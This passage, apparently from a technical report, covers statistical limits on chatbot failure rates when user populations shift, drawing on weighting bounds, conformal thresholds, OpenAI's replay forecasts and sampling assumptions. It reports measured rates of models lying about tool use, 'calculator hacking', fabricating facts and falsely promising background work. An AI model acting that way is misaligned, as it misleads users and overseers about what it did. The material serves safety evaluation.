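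- ρ measures how closely the missing part of the weight is related to the missing part of the failure probability. It is 1 in the worst case and 0 if the two are unrelated. (The paper defines ρ as a squared correlation, but the bound needs the absolute correlation.)

Suppose the failure rate is 0.1%, both in the test and after weighting, and the representation doesn't help predict which prompts fail. Then σ is √(0.001 × 0.999), or 0.0316. With ν = 2, C_Y = C_D = 0.3 and ρ = 1, the added term is 0.57 percentage points, so the limit rises to about 0.67%. The next table varies only the two hidden factors.

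| C_Y | C_D | Limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.16% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.67% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 6.4% |

The right value of C_Y depends on whether failures are spread over many prompts or concentrated in a few. C_Y is 0 if every prompt has the same small chance of failure, because knowing more about a prompt then doesn't help predict failures. It is 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does, because the full text then determines the result. A developer who suspects that certain wordings reliably get past a chatbot's refusals therefore has no basis for assuming that C_Y is 0.3.

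The added term shrinks only with the square root of the failure rate, like the chi-squared bound. With the same factors as in the worked example, a failure rate of 0.01% gives a limit of 0.19%, before allowing for sampling error. If a test finds no failures, the weighted estimate and σ are both zero, so the developer would need to use upper limits for both instead.

### Choosing the hidden factors

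The data cannot determine ρ, C_Y and C_D without failure labels for real prompts. Lin and colleagues suggest two ways to estimate plausible values. One is to compare the representation with a richer one and measure how much the extra information improves the predictions and changes the weights. The other is to remove some features and measure the effect. Both methods assume that the information still missing matters about as much as the information used for the comparison.

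When labels are available, the calculation can start from the measured performance and work back to the hidden factors. In experiments with GPT-4.1, Lin and colleagues used MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and altered versions of the same problems. Some alterations changed only surface details such as numbers, while others changed the logic needed to solve the problem. The doubly robust estimate was too optimistic for both kinds of change, and more so when the logic had changed. Lin and colleagues then increased the product of the three hidden factors until the bound matched the measured performance.

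Most of the representations tested, including those from the older language models BERT and RoBERTa, barely distinguished the original problems from those with altered logic. Their values of ν² were close to 1, so a developer using them could have concluded that the two populations were nearly identical. GPT-4.1's own representation showed a large difference and needed the smallest allowance for hidden factors.

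The researchers also used the bound to train models. In one experiment, the labels depended on ten known features of Amazon reviews, and in each of 100 runs they hid a random selection of those features. The more important the hidden features were, the more training with the bound improved on the standard doubly robust method.

Two other datasets had hidden factors of unknown strength. One contained sentences rated for how positive they sounded, with a shift in how positive the writers had meant them to be. Training worked best when the product of the hidden factors was about 0.8. The other was for detecting hate speech, with a shift from Reddit comments to Gab comments. The best value for that dataset was about 0.06, and larger values eventually made performance worse.

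These settings worked best for training, so they are only indirect evidence about the strength of the hidden factors. But they show how much the limit can depend on the choice. In the chatbot example, it would be 0.48% with a product of 0.06 and 5.2% with a product of 0.8.

### Thresholds moved without a correction

Several experiments measured the effect of choosing a threshold under one set of conditions and using it under another. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested small language models on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A model answered only when its confidence passed a threshold, which was meant to keep the error rate on the questions it answered to at most 10%.

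The share of wrong answers from Qwen3-4B rose to 20.3% when a threshold chosen with one prompt template was used with another that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Choosing a new threshold with labelled examples from the new template reduced the share to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36.0% of the questions instead of 67.4%. A template with more formal wording caused no such problem, with 7.8% of answers wrong.

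Importance weighting could not have corrected the reasoning result. The questions came from the same source, so their weights would all have been about 1. The model responded to them differently, which violates the covariate shift assumption.

Weighting is better suited to another of their experiments, in which the share of hard questions rose from a third to half. With the old threshold, more than 10% of answers were wrong in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, neither model exceeded 10% in any trial, but Gemma-3-4B did in 11% of trials.

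The figure of 47% slightly exaggerates the effect of the shift. Even without a shift, Qwen3-4B exceeded the budget in 11% of trials, although the method was meant to allow only 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration sample. They also chose the best of 100 thresholds without correcting for the number of candidates, which is another likely cause. Random variation in the test questions may also have contributed.

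They also compared weighting with collecting new labels. When they moved Llama from MMLU-Pro to ARC Challenge, an easier set of questions, it could answer 29% of them with the original calibration and 38% with weighting. Calibrating on 100 labelled ARC questions raised this to 56%, and calibrating on 500 raised it to 70%. A few hundred labels are enough for a failure limit of 10%, but a limit of 0.1% would again need about 3,000 labelled prompts without a failure, as many as the original test.

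Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, applied thresholds set on ARC Challenge to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. All five models tested exceeded the 20% error budget, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Rescaling the models' confidence separately for each task reduced the excess for Gemma3-12B from 12.6 points to 0.9, but Llama3.1-8B stayed about 30 points over budget because its confidence was too weakly related to whether its answers were correct for any rescaling to help.

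A more encouraging result comes from a study of AI agents that act through software tools. Each tool call contains several pieces of information, such as a recipient and the text of a message. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied filters that block information when it seems to come from an untrusted source. They set the filters' thresholds using three groups of tools and tested them on a fourth, holding out each group in turn for six models, which gave 24 cases. A single threshold chosen for average risk kept violations for the most sensitive destinations within a 2% limit in 12 cases. Separate thresholds for different types of information did so in all 24, and the highest violation rate was 1.5%.

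In the main comparison, the separate thresholds blocked or changed 31% of harmless items, compared with 16% for the single threshold. Rahman and colleagues call the results on unseen tools "empirical compliance" and use "certificate" only when calibration and test data are exchangeable or when they have recalibrated the thresholds.

### When to refuse a certificate

A method that must always recommend a threshold will sometimes recommend an unsafe one. Shen's procedure could decline to recommend one. It declined for 19 of 22 combinations of model and task at an error budget of 20%, and for all 22 at 10%. Each calibration set had only 200 questions, so in some cases the procedure may have declined because it had too little data rather than because the model was poor.

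*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examines when a method can issue a certificate under covariate shift. The system must answer at least a given share of users' questions and get no more than a given share of those answers wrong. Without the first requirement, a system could meet any error limit by answering almost nothing. The method receives labelled test questions and unlabelled real ones, then either certifies a threshold or refuses to certify one.

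They prove that, given only a cap on the weights, no method can be both valid and reliably useful. Suppose a system must answer at least half of the questions and get at most half of its answers wrong, and the weights may be as large as 2. For any amount of data, there is a case where the system comfortably meets both requirements but a valid method still refuses at least half the time.

Prompts rarely repeat exactly, so a sample of real prompts cannot show how the weights vary among prompts that look alike, and failures may be concentrated where the weights are high. The density-ratio limit, G · b, is still valid because it assumes the worst case. But it can certify only systems whose failure rate in the test is far below the requirement.

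More certificates become possible under the earlier assumption that only the mix of predefined classes changes, which gives all prompts within a class the same weight. Liu and colleagues compared methods in 1,024 simulated settings, with at least 1,000 repetitions of each. The method given the exact weights produced certificates in 583 settings, and the one that estimated a weight for each class produced them in 8. Neither produced a false certificate. A simpler method that used its estimates without a margin for error produced certificates in all 1,024 settings, but in 662 of them false certificates were significantly too frequent.

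In one setting, the method with exact weights needed about 16,000 examples to issue a certificate every time, while the method with estimated weights needed about a million. The methods also differ in other ways, so estimating the weights may account for only part of the gap. The method with estimated weights did worse with finer classes. With about a million examples, it always issued a certificate with four classes, did so 72% of the time with eight, and never did with sixteen. A developer who splits requests finely to avoid hidden differences may therefore have too little data to estimate the weights.

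Liu and colleagues also moved two language models from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, to NewsQA, which uses news articles. The models had to answer at least 60% of questions with no more than 10% of answers wrong. The method with estimated weights issued no certificate in any of the 2,000 trials. For Llama-3-8B, the simpler method issued a certificate in 99.9% of its trials, even though 27.8% of the model's answers were actually wrong.

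The labels later supported the refusals to issue a certificate. To keep errors within 10%, Llama-3-8B could have answered only about 5% of the questions, and the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 21%. More data would not have helped either model meet the requirement. The refusals alone could not have shown this, because the method also refused in hundreds of simulated settings where exact weights would have allowed a certificate.

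## How much chatbot populations differ in practice

To choose a radius for the family of populations, a developer can look at how much users' prompts have changed over time. Little public evidence exists because companies keep users' conversations private. In the largest study, OpenAI researchers replayed old ChatGPT conversations with newer models and compared the results with failure rates after release.

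### Forecasts from replayed conversations

For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the researchers picked user messages at random from conversations with the model then in use and had the new model reply to each, given the conversation up to that point. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with each kind was the forecast. The researchers checked the forecast after release by grading real conversations with the new model in the same way. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026, when GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were in use.

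Here, a prompt x is the whole conversation so far. The test distribution P is what users sent to the old model, and the deployment distribution Q is what users sent to the new one.

Eleven of the categories are kinds of content that OpenAI disallows, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before release. They revised them afterwards because they had made the replay more realistic, but before looking at the outcomes. The table shows seven of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

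| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Over the three releases after GPT-5, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, while OpenAI's standard test, which consists of prompts that had caused failures before, was right in 7. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the replay's predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

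However, the replay did not beat the simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 had. The replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, by a score that penalises a forecast for making the observed number of failures unlikely. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less. Its poor average came mostly from misses in two categories, fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

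Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. A developer who published the forecast as an upper limit, even after allowing for a density ratio of 10, would have set the limit too low.

### The effect of the prompts alone

Such a forecast can fail because users' prompts changed or because the replay did not reproduce the conditions of the real service. To separate the two causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through the same model, which let them make three comparisons.

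| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations, against its real rates | Replay conditions |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, against GPT-5.4 replayed on its own | Prompts |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, against its real rates | Both |

When only the prompts differed, the largest change in any category was a factor of about 2.5. The replay conditions caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main reason was software that generated replies differently from the real service. They have since corrected this problem.

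This comparison of prompts is unusually relevant to choosing a radius because it holds q(x) fixed and changes only the population. But it measures only one change, between two models released about three months apart. The conversations with GPT-5.4 came from a two-week period that began a week after release, so the comparison misses the first week of use and any later changes.

Some of the rates are also too low to measure precisely. In a sample of 200,000 conversations, a rate of 1.5 per 100,000 is three cases. A rate this low can appear to triple by chance, from two failures in one sample to six in another of the same size. If the true rates were equal, at least six of the eight failures would land in the second sample 14% of the time. OpenAI does not expect the method to work for failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

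Rates also changed within the lifetime of a single model. For a typical category, they varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also updated its system prompts during these periods, so users were not the only cause. The researchers concluded that they should probably have used only the most recent conversations for their forecasts.

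The study covers only part of OpenAI's traffic. The researchers left out:

- users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models
- Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT does not keep in a user's history
- employees' conversations
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- the API, through which other companies build their own products
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- conversations with file attachments

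The study also covered only the "Thinking" versions of the models. These gaps could hide larger shifts. Someone planning misuse might prefer a Temporary Chat, and a single company that builds a product on the API can bring in a new population of users overnight.

Agents such as Codex are harder to replay, because their replies depend on files, websites and programs that may have changed since the original conversation. In a separate experiment, the researchers replayed about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given Codex, with another model imitating the responses of the agent's tools. A judge model, shown a real run and a replay, mistook the replay for the real run in 11.6% of pairs at first. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the imitating model had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions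 of online services.

OpenAI used the method again for its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and compared the resulting rates with the real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, even though the model and prompts were the same. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the replay software too much since making them. The card therefore adds evidence about the replay's accuracy but no second measurement of how much the prompts had changed.

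### Prompts from two or three years earlier

Outside auditors have no access to ChatGPT's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public dataset of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Volunteers got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish what they typed. OpenAI's researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to forecast how often each model would misbehave. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

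These average errors are small for prompts that old, but a limit has to hold for the bad cases too. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog, reports that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, a factor of about 11. A forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 replies is compatible with a real rate from about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

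The average errors in the post are higher than those in the paper.

| | Paper | Blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Categories | 20 | 19 |
| Mean error for misaligned behaviour, if the grader sees the model's reasoning | 2.5× | 3.6× |
| The same, if the grader doesn't see it | 3.1× | 4.0× |

Sheahan and Carroll attribute such differences to the two extra models. If that is the whole explanation, the errors for o3 and GPT-5 must have averaged about 5 or 6, even though people used those models closer to WildChat's time. The post's list of categories also differs slightly, adding biological risk and omitting sexual content involving minors and signs that the model suspects a test.

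The forecasts were much worse for failures in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools or works through many steps. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors in the six categories most related to these tasks, which include lying about tools and falsely promising to work in the background, were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few very large errors probably account for most of that figure. An error factor can't be below 1, so errors 37 times as large must average at least 37, yet the mean was 3.6 across all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, which include these six. Both numbers can be right if they are different kinds of average. Sheahan and Carroll call the 37-fold figure "raw", which may mean that they left out the usual correction for categories with few or no cases.

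WildChat contains little that resembles such work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often on WildChat prompts as in real use, although people wrote those prompts long before any model behaved that way. Old prompts can expose a new failure if it occurs in ordinary conversation.

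None of these factors is a density ratio. The WildChat errors come from both the difference in prompts and imperfections in the replay, so an 11-fold error is not proof that any prompt became 11 times as common.

### Differences between months, user groups and places

WildChat also records when each prompt arrived and roughly where it came from, so researchers can compare populations within the collection. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, built 192 pairs of populations from its English prompts. The populations in each pair differed in time, in location, or in how early and how heavily people had used the service.

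For each pair, they trained one copy of a small language model on prompts and replies from the first population and another copy on prompts and replies from the second. Both copies then answered 100 new prompts from the second population, and GPT-4o chose the better answer to each. The loss rate is the share of these comparisons that the copy trained on the first population lost. The table gives the average loss rate over three base models, along with MAUVE, a measure of similarity that groups prompts by meaning and compares how common each group is in the two samples. A MAUVE score of 1 means the samples are alike, and random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96.

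| Populations differ in | MAUVE | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The overall loss rate was 73%, which Seegmiller and Preum describe as a large drop in performance. The rate counts losses regardless of their size, so a copy could have a high loss rate even if it lost each contest only narrowly. Two equally good copies would each lose about half of the contests that did not end in a tie. By that standard, training on older prompts did little harm, since the copy lost 44% and won 37%. The two training sets also overlapped in time, because the second included the earlier months.

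The results for user groups and locations are far more lopsided, and some of the gap may come from a few prolific people. Seegmiller and Preum found that heavy users often reused the same template, so the prompts used to train a copy may include near-duplicates of the test prompts. Among the examples they print, both prompts from Pennsylvania are requests for scripts about college sport, and two from Massachusetts are requests for "vividly detailed" stories. These look more like the habits of individuals than of states. In a product with few users, though, a few people can make up much of the population.

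The study shows that real populations differ a great deal, but its numbers can't be converted into a radius. The contests compare two models, whereas a limit on R(Q) concerns one fixed model. Each MAUVE score used only 1,000 prompts from each population, so it is insensitive to the rare prompts that can determine the largest density ratio. MAUVE also doesn't track the loss rate closely. User groups were more alike than time periods by this measure, but their loss rate was twice as high.

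### From past shifts to a radius

A change in the failure rate of a fixed model does reveal something about the density ratio. Dividing the formula for R(Q) by R(P) gives

R(Q)/R(P) = Σ [P(x) · q(x)/R(P)] · [Q(x)/P(x)], summing over all prompts x.

The first bracket is the share of the test's failures that come from prompt x, and these shares add up to 1. The factor by which the failure rate changes is therefore an average of the density ratios, weighted by these shares. If the rate triples, at least one prompt must have become at least three times as common.

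The reasoning does not work in reverse, because an average can include values much larger than itself. If half of the failures came from prompts that have since disappeared, and the other half from prompts that are now six times as common, the rate also triples. Prompts on which the model never fails have no weight in the average. They could become 1,000 times as common without affecting the failure rate, but the next model might fail on them.

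A fall in the failure rate shows almost nothing about the density ratio. If the rate drops from 0.03% to 0.01%, the failing prompts have become rarer, and the other prompts need to be only 1.0002 times as common as before to make up the difference. OpenAI's error factor treats rises and falls alike, so the factor of 2.5 shows a density ratio of at least 2.5 only if the rate rose from GPT-5.2's conversations to GPT-5.4's and the difference was not due to chance.

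A developer might still start with 2.5. If 3,000 tests produce no failures, this gives an upper limit of 0.25% on the failure rate, but the choice of 2.5 has no confidence level.

A long record of releases could supply something like a bound. Suppose a developer measures how much the change in prompts shifts the failure rates at every release, and the next release is no different in kind from the previous n. The chance that it brings the largest shift so far is 1 in n + 1, which is 50% after one release, 25% after three and 5% after 19. OpenAI's three releases after GPT-5 took about seven months, so 19 releases at that pace would take nearly four years. Even then, the record would bound only the shift in the failure rates that the developer had tracked, and the density ratio could be higher than that shift.

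Knowing who was in the tested population is more useful, because a group's density ratio relative to that population is at most one divided by the group's share of it. Each location in the study by Seegmiller and Preum supplied at least 6,000 of about 479,000 prompts, so its density ratio relative to the whole collection is at most about 80. After 3,000 tests without a failure on prompts drawn at random from the collection, the failure rate would be below 8% at every location. Each user group supplied at least 11,000 prompts, which lowers the limit to about 4.4%.

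Past releases are a guide to future ones only while the kind of change stays the same. The GPT-5 releases mostly gave existing ChatGPT users a better version of a familiar product. The researchers warn that new tools, new applications, world events, changes in privacy settings and the time of year can all alter the mix of conversations. They also caution that their results are not evidence of robustness to a sudden change in a model's abilities.

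The replay in the original safety overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given Codex. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to the card about dots, always-on agents that run on the same model. OpenAI had cautioned in the GPT-5.6 card that results from internal use do not directly measure safety outside the company, because the two populations differ.

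## Sampling assumptions a transferable bound needs

Every limit for unknown users is b, the upper limit on the failure rate for the test distribution, enlarged to cover other populations. If the developer did not draw the test prompts independently and at random from that distribution, b can be too low, and so can every limit calculated from it.

### The five conditions in IEC 61508

The Sizewell B calculation depended on five conditions from the IEC (2000), which publishes IEC 61508. Not all of them matter for a chatbot.

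| Condition | For a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Test inputs follow the same distribution as inputs in operation | A family of user populations can replace it, if the test prompts are a random sample from a stated distribution |
| Test runs are independent | Still necessary, and easy to violate |
| Some mechanism detects every failure | Still necessary, and harder, because a judge has to assess each reply |
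| More than 100 tests | Unnecessary with the exact formula |
| No failures | Unnecessary with the Clopper-Pearson limit |

The fourth condition matters little even with IEC's approximate formula. For 100 tests at 95% confidence, the approximate formula gives a bound of 3.00% and the exact formula gives 2.95%.

IEC also accepts records of past operation in place of tests. An operator may combine records from several sites if the software version is identical, the inputs have a "similar" profile and the sites report failures effectively. A chatbot developer could count judged replies from real traffic in the same way, but only replies from the current model with its current system prompt.

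Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, argue that "similar" is not enough. Their example is software with a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job. The supplier's records contain no use of this mode. A new customer's inputs match the records except for one combination, which happens to switch the mode on, and the software fails despite its long clean record. The earlier allowance for a share d of entirely new traffic would cover this case, provided d includes everything sent while the mode is on. (A third edition of this part of the standard, which Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* lists as in development, revises IEC's guidance on past operation.)

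Ladkin and Littlewood also warn of hidden influences. One developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working as intended when they switched on a GPS jammer. A chatbot might similarly depend on a search tool that works during the test but is overloaded in real use.

### Random selection from a stated population

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST as AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that a benchmark score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to them.

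On a fixed list of questions, only the model's replies vary, so a tester can make the estimate as precise as they like by asking each question more times. An estimate of generalized accuracy also depends on which questions were included, and repetition does not remove that uncertainty. NIST's *New Report* notes that two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

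If a chatbot gives ten replies to each of 3,000 prompts and none of the replies fails, the 95% upper limit on its average failure rate is 0.01% for those prompts, but still 0.1% for the population from which the tester drew them.

Keller and colleagues get narrower intervals for generalized accuracy by using mixed models, which make assumptions about how difficulty varies between questions. Mixed models can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. The models they tested averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. On the first set, they answered any one question more consistently, but their scores varied more between questions. If a test finds no failures, however, a mixed model has no variation to fit, and the limit on the failure rate would depend on the tester's assumptions.

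Hand-written prompts are not, by default, a sample from a wider population. If a team writes 3,000 prompts, there is no list of the others it might have written, and no prompt had a known probability of being chosen. Another team with the same instructions could write a very different set. P(x) is therefore undefined outside the 3,000 prompts, so nobody can say whether a prompt is ten times as common in use as in the test.

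The simplest remedy is to collect a much larger pool of prompts, publish it or describe how it was made, and draw the test prompts from it at random. Another is to have a language model write the prompts from fixed instructions, each in a separate random run. This defines a distribution from which anyone with the same model can draw more prompts. Neither remedy makes the prompts resemble those of real users, but the developer can at least state what the test distribution is.

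*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that 17.1% of the benchmarks it covered used random or stratified sampling, while 27.0% used convenience samples, meaning whatever items were available. Its example of a convenience sample is a set of questions from a no-calculator mathematics exam, where the numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

Collecting more data does not correct bias in how the data were selected. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) illustrates this with PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users rated the replies. When the selection was not random, the error remained as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

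When failures are rare, a larger biased sample can turn a correct upper limit into a false one. Suppose a chatbot fails on 0.2% of the prompts in the intended population, but the tester tends to pick easier prompts, on which it fails 0.05% of the time. With 1,000 tests, the 95% upper limit is at least 0.3%, which is above the true rate. With 30,000 tests, the tester would expect about 15 failures and a limit near 0.08%, less than half the true rate.

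### Prompts that share a template

Test writers often produce many prompts from one template by changing a name or a substance. If the chatbot fails on one of these prompts, it is more likely to fail on the others. The correlation ρ between results from the same template is 0 if sharing a template makes no difference and 1 if the prompts always pass or fail together.

With m prompts per template, the effective number of tests is

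N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ).

The denominator is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) credits to Kish's work on survey sampling. For 3,000 prompts from 300 templates, with ten prompts per template and a within-template correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The 3,000 prompts therefore count as about 811 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures rises from 0.10% to 0.37%.

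Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that using 811 in the usual formula is only a rough method, because the design effect describes the variance of an estimate. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which draws each template's failure rate from a beta distribution. With the same correlation, its limit is 0.23%. The highest possible limit for a correlation of 0.3 is 0.31%, reached when about 1% of templates fail 30% of the time and the rest never fail. Using 811 is therefore conservative for a clean test.

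| What the tester assumes | Equivalent independent tests | 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| The 300 templates are the whole population, in equal shares | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| Templates are a random sample, correlation 0.3, beta-binomial model | About 1,300 | 0.23% |
| The same correlation, with failures arranged in the worst way | About 970 | 0.31% |
| The same correlation, using the design effect | 811 | 0.37% |
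| Templates are a random sample, correlation unknown | 300 | 1.0% |

The first row corresponds to NIST's benchmark accuracy, and the others to generalized accuracy. The last row needs no assumption about the correlation, because one prompt from each template would already provide 300 independent tests.

A tester can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures. The estimate has to come from an earlier test that had failures or from a similar model, and it may not carry over. Standard corrections don't solve this problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) adjusts the standard error for groups of related questions, and *evalci* (2026) repeatedly resamples whole groups. If the model passes every test, both methods give an uncertainty of zero.

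These corrections can also be unreliable when some tests fail. *GYROval* reports that such standard errors tend to be too small when there are fewer than about 50 groups. *Position* (2025) simulated grouped questions and found that, of the methods it compared, only a Bayesian model of the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

The better solution is to use more templates. With 1,000 templates of three prompts each and a correlation of 0.3, the 3,000 prompts count as 1,875 independent ones, and the limit is 0.16%.

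### Repeat users and long conversations

Prompts from the same person also tend to resemble one another, but whether this matters depends on how the tester selects them. *GYROval* cites Abadie and colleagues on this point. If the tester draws 3,000 prompts independently from a log of a billion, the tests are independent draws from that log even if some users sent thousands of prompts. The calculation for templates applies if the tester instead draws 300 users and takes ten prompts from each.

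Taking one prompt per user avoids correlation between prompts from the same user but changes the test distribution. Someone who uses the chatbot once a month then counts as much as someone who uses it all day, so heavy users' prompts can be far more common in deployment than in the test.

Each reply in a conversation also depends on what came before. Ladkin and Littlewood treat everything a program receives between one reset and the next as a single input. By that rule, 3,000 replies in 150 conversations of 20 turns count as 150 tests. If none contains a failure, the 95% upper limit on the share of conversations with a failure is 2.0%. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations does not fully reset between them, so the tester should either use a new account for each test or include the user's history in the input.

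The same rule applies to experts who try to break a model. Kaur counts a campaign of a hundred attempts, each informed by the last, as one trial. A second trial has to start again with a different tester or random seed and no shared information.

IEC suggests thinning long operating records. In its example, a program has run 7.5 million times, and the assessors estimate that every hundredth run meets the conditions, so they count 75,000 runs.

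Developers' reports rarely contain enough detail for such corrections. Kaur examined the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. The card reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a reply judged more harmful than a reference refusal. The model replied five times to each prompt. Readers can calculate a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts, but they can't calculate one for the share of harmful replies, which is closer to what users experience. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and tests, and found no information on how far the tests depended on one another.

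### Allowing for doubt about independence

Sometimes all the tests share an unnoticed fault. For example, the test account might have a content filter that ordinary users don't have. Every test might then pass whatever the chatbot's real failure rate, and running more tests would not help.

Conservative Bayesian inference can include a doubt of this kind in the calculation. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, but in the conservative version assessors state only the beliefs they can justify. They then calculate the lowest confidence in the claim that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give after the test.

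*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) applies this to tests that may be correlated. The model's two unknowns are the failure rate, x, and the probability, λ, that one failure is followed by another. The tests are independent if λ equals x. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, so the chance of seeing no failures is 1 − x however many tests are run.

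Suppose an assessor uses one of the priors in the paper, which has an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and gives 63% confidence before testing that the rate is below this level. The assessor also sees a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated. Salako and Zhao's formula then gives the following confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

| Clean tests | Confidence if the tests are certainly independent | Lowest confidence with a 5% doubt |
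|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 17% |

Confidence falls after a certain point because a very long clean run suggests that the tests are correlated. Under this prior, a system had only about a 1% chance of passing a million independent tests. If the tests were fully correlated, it would almost certainly pass them all, even with a failure rate slightly above the limit. Correlation therefore becomes the more likely explanation, even though the assessor initially gave it only a 5% chance. Salako and Zhao prove that confidence eventually falls towards zero whenever the assessor allows any chance of positive correlation. Negative correlation has no noticeable effect, because it makes long clean runs less likely.

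In this example, no number of clean tests gives more than about 83% confidence, and even a 1% doubt keeps the maximum just below 95%. These are worst cases, and a less pessimistic prior would give higher confidence. The model also links each test only to the one before and can't represent a system that changes over time.

An assessor can reduce the doubt by looking for its causes. One way is to test what Kaur calls a positive control, a model known to be capable of the harmful behaviour. If that model also passes every test, the tests are probably missing failures.

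In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), a test run with a few failures sometimes supports more confidence than a run with no failures. This makes sense if the failures are isolated, because they are evidence that the tests don't all pass or fail together. But each additional failure requires many more tests. An assessor who starts with too little confidence can only lose confidence from a long run with no failures.

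A transferable bound needs records that show when each failure occurred, and the type of failure may matter too. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied software that decides whether a self-driving car's planned action is safe. They found that failing to separate false alarms from missed dangers in the records could lead to overconfident claims, even when assessors tried to use the records cautiously.

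### People outside the sampling frame

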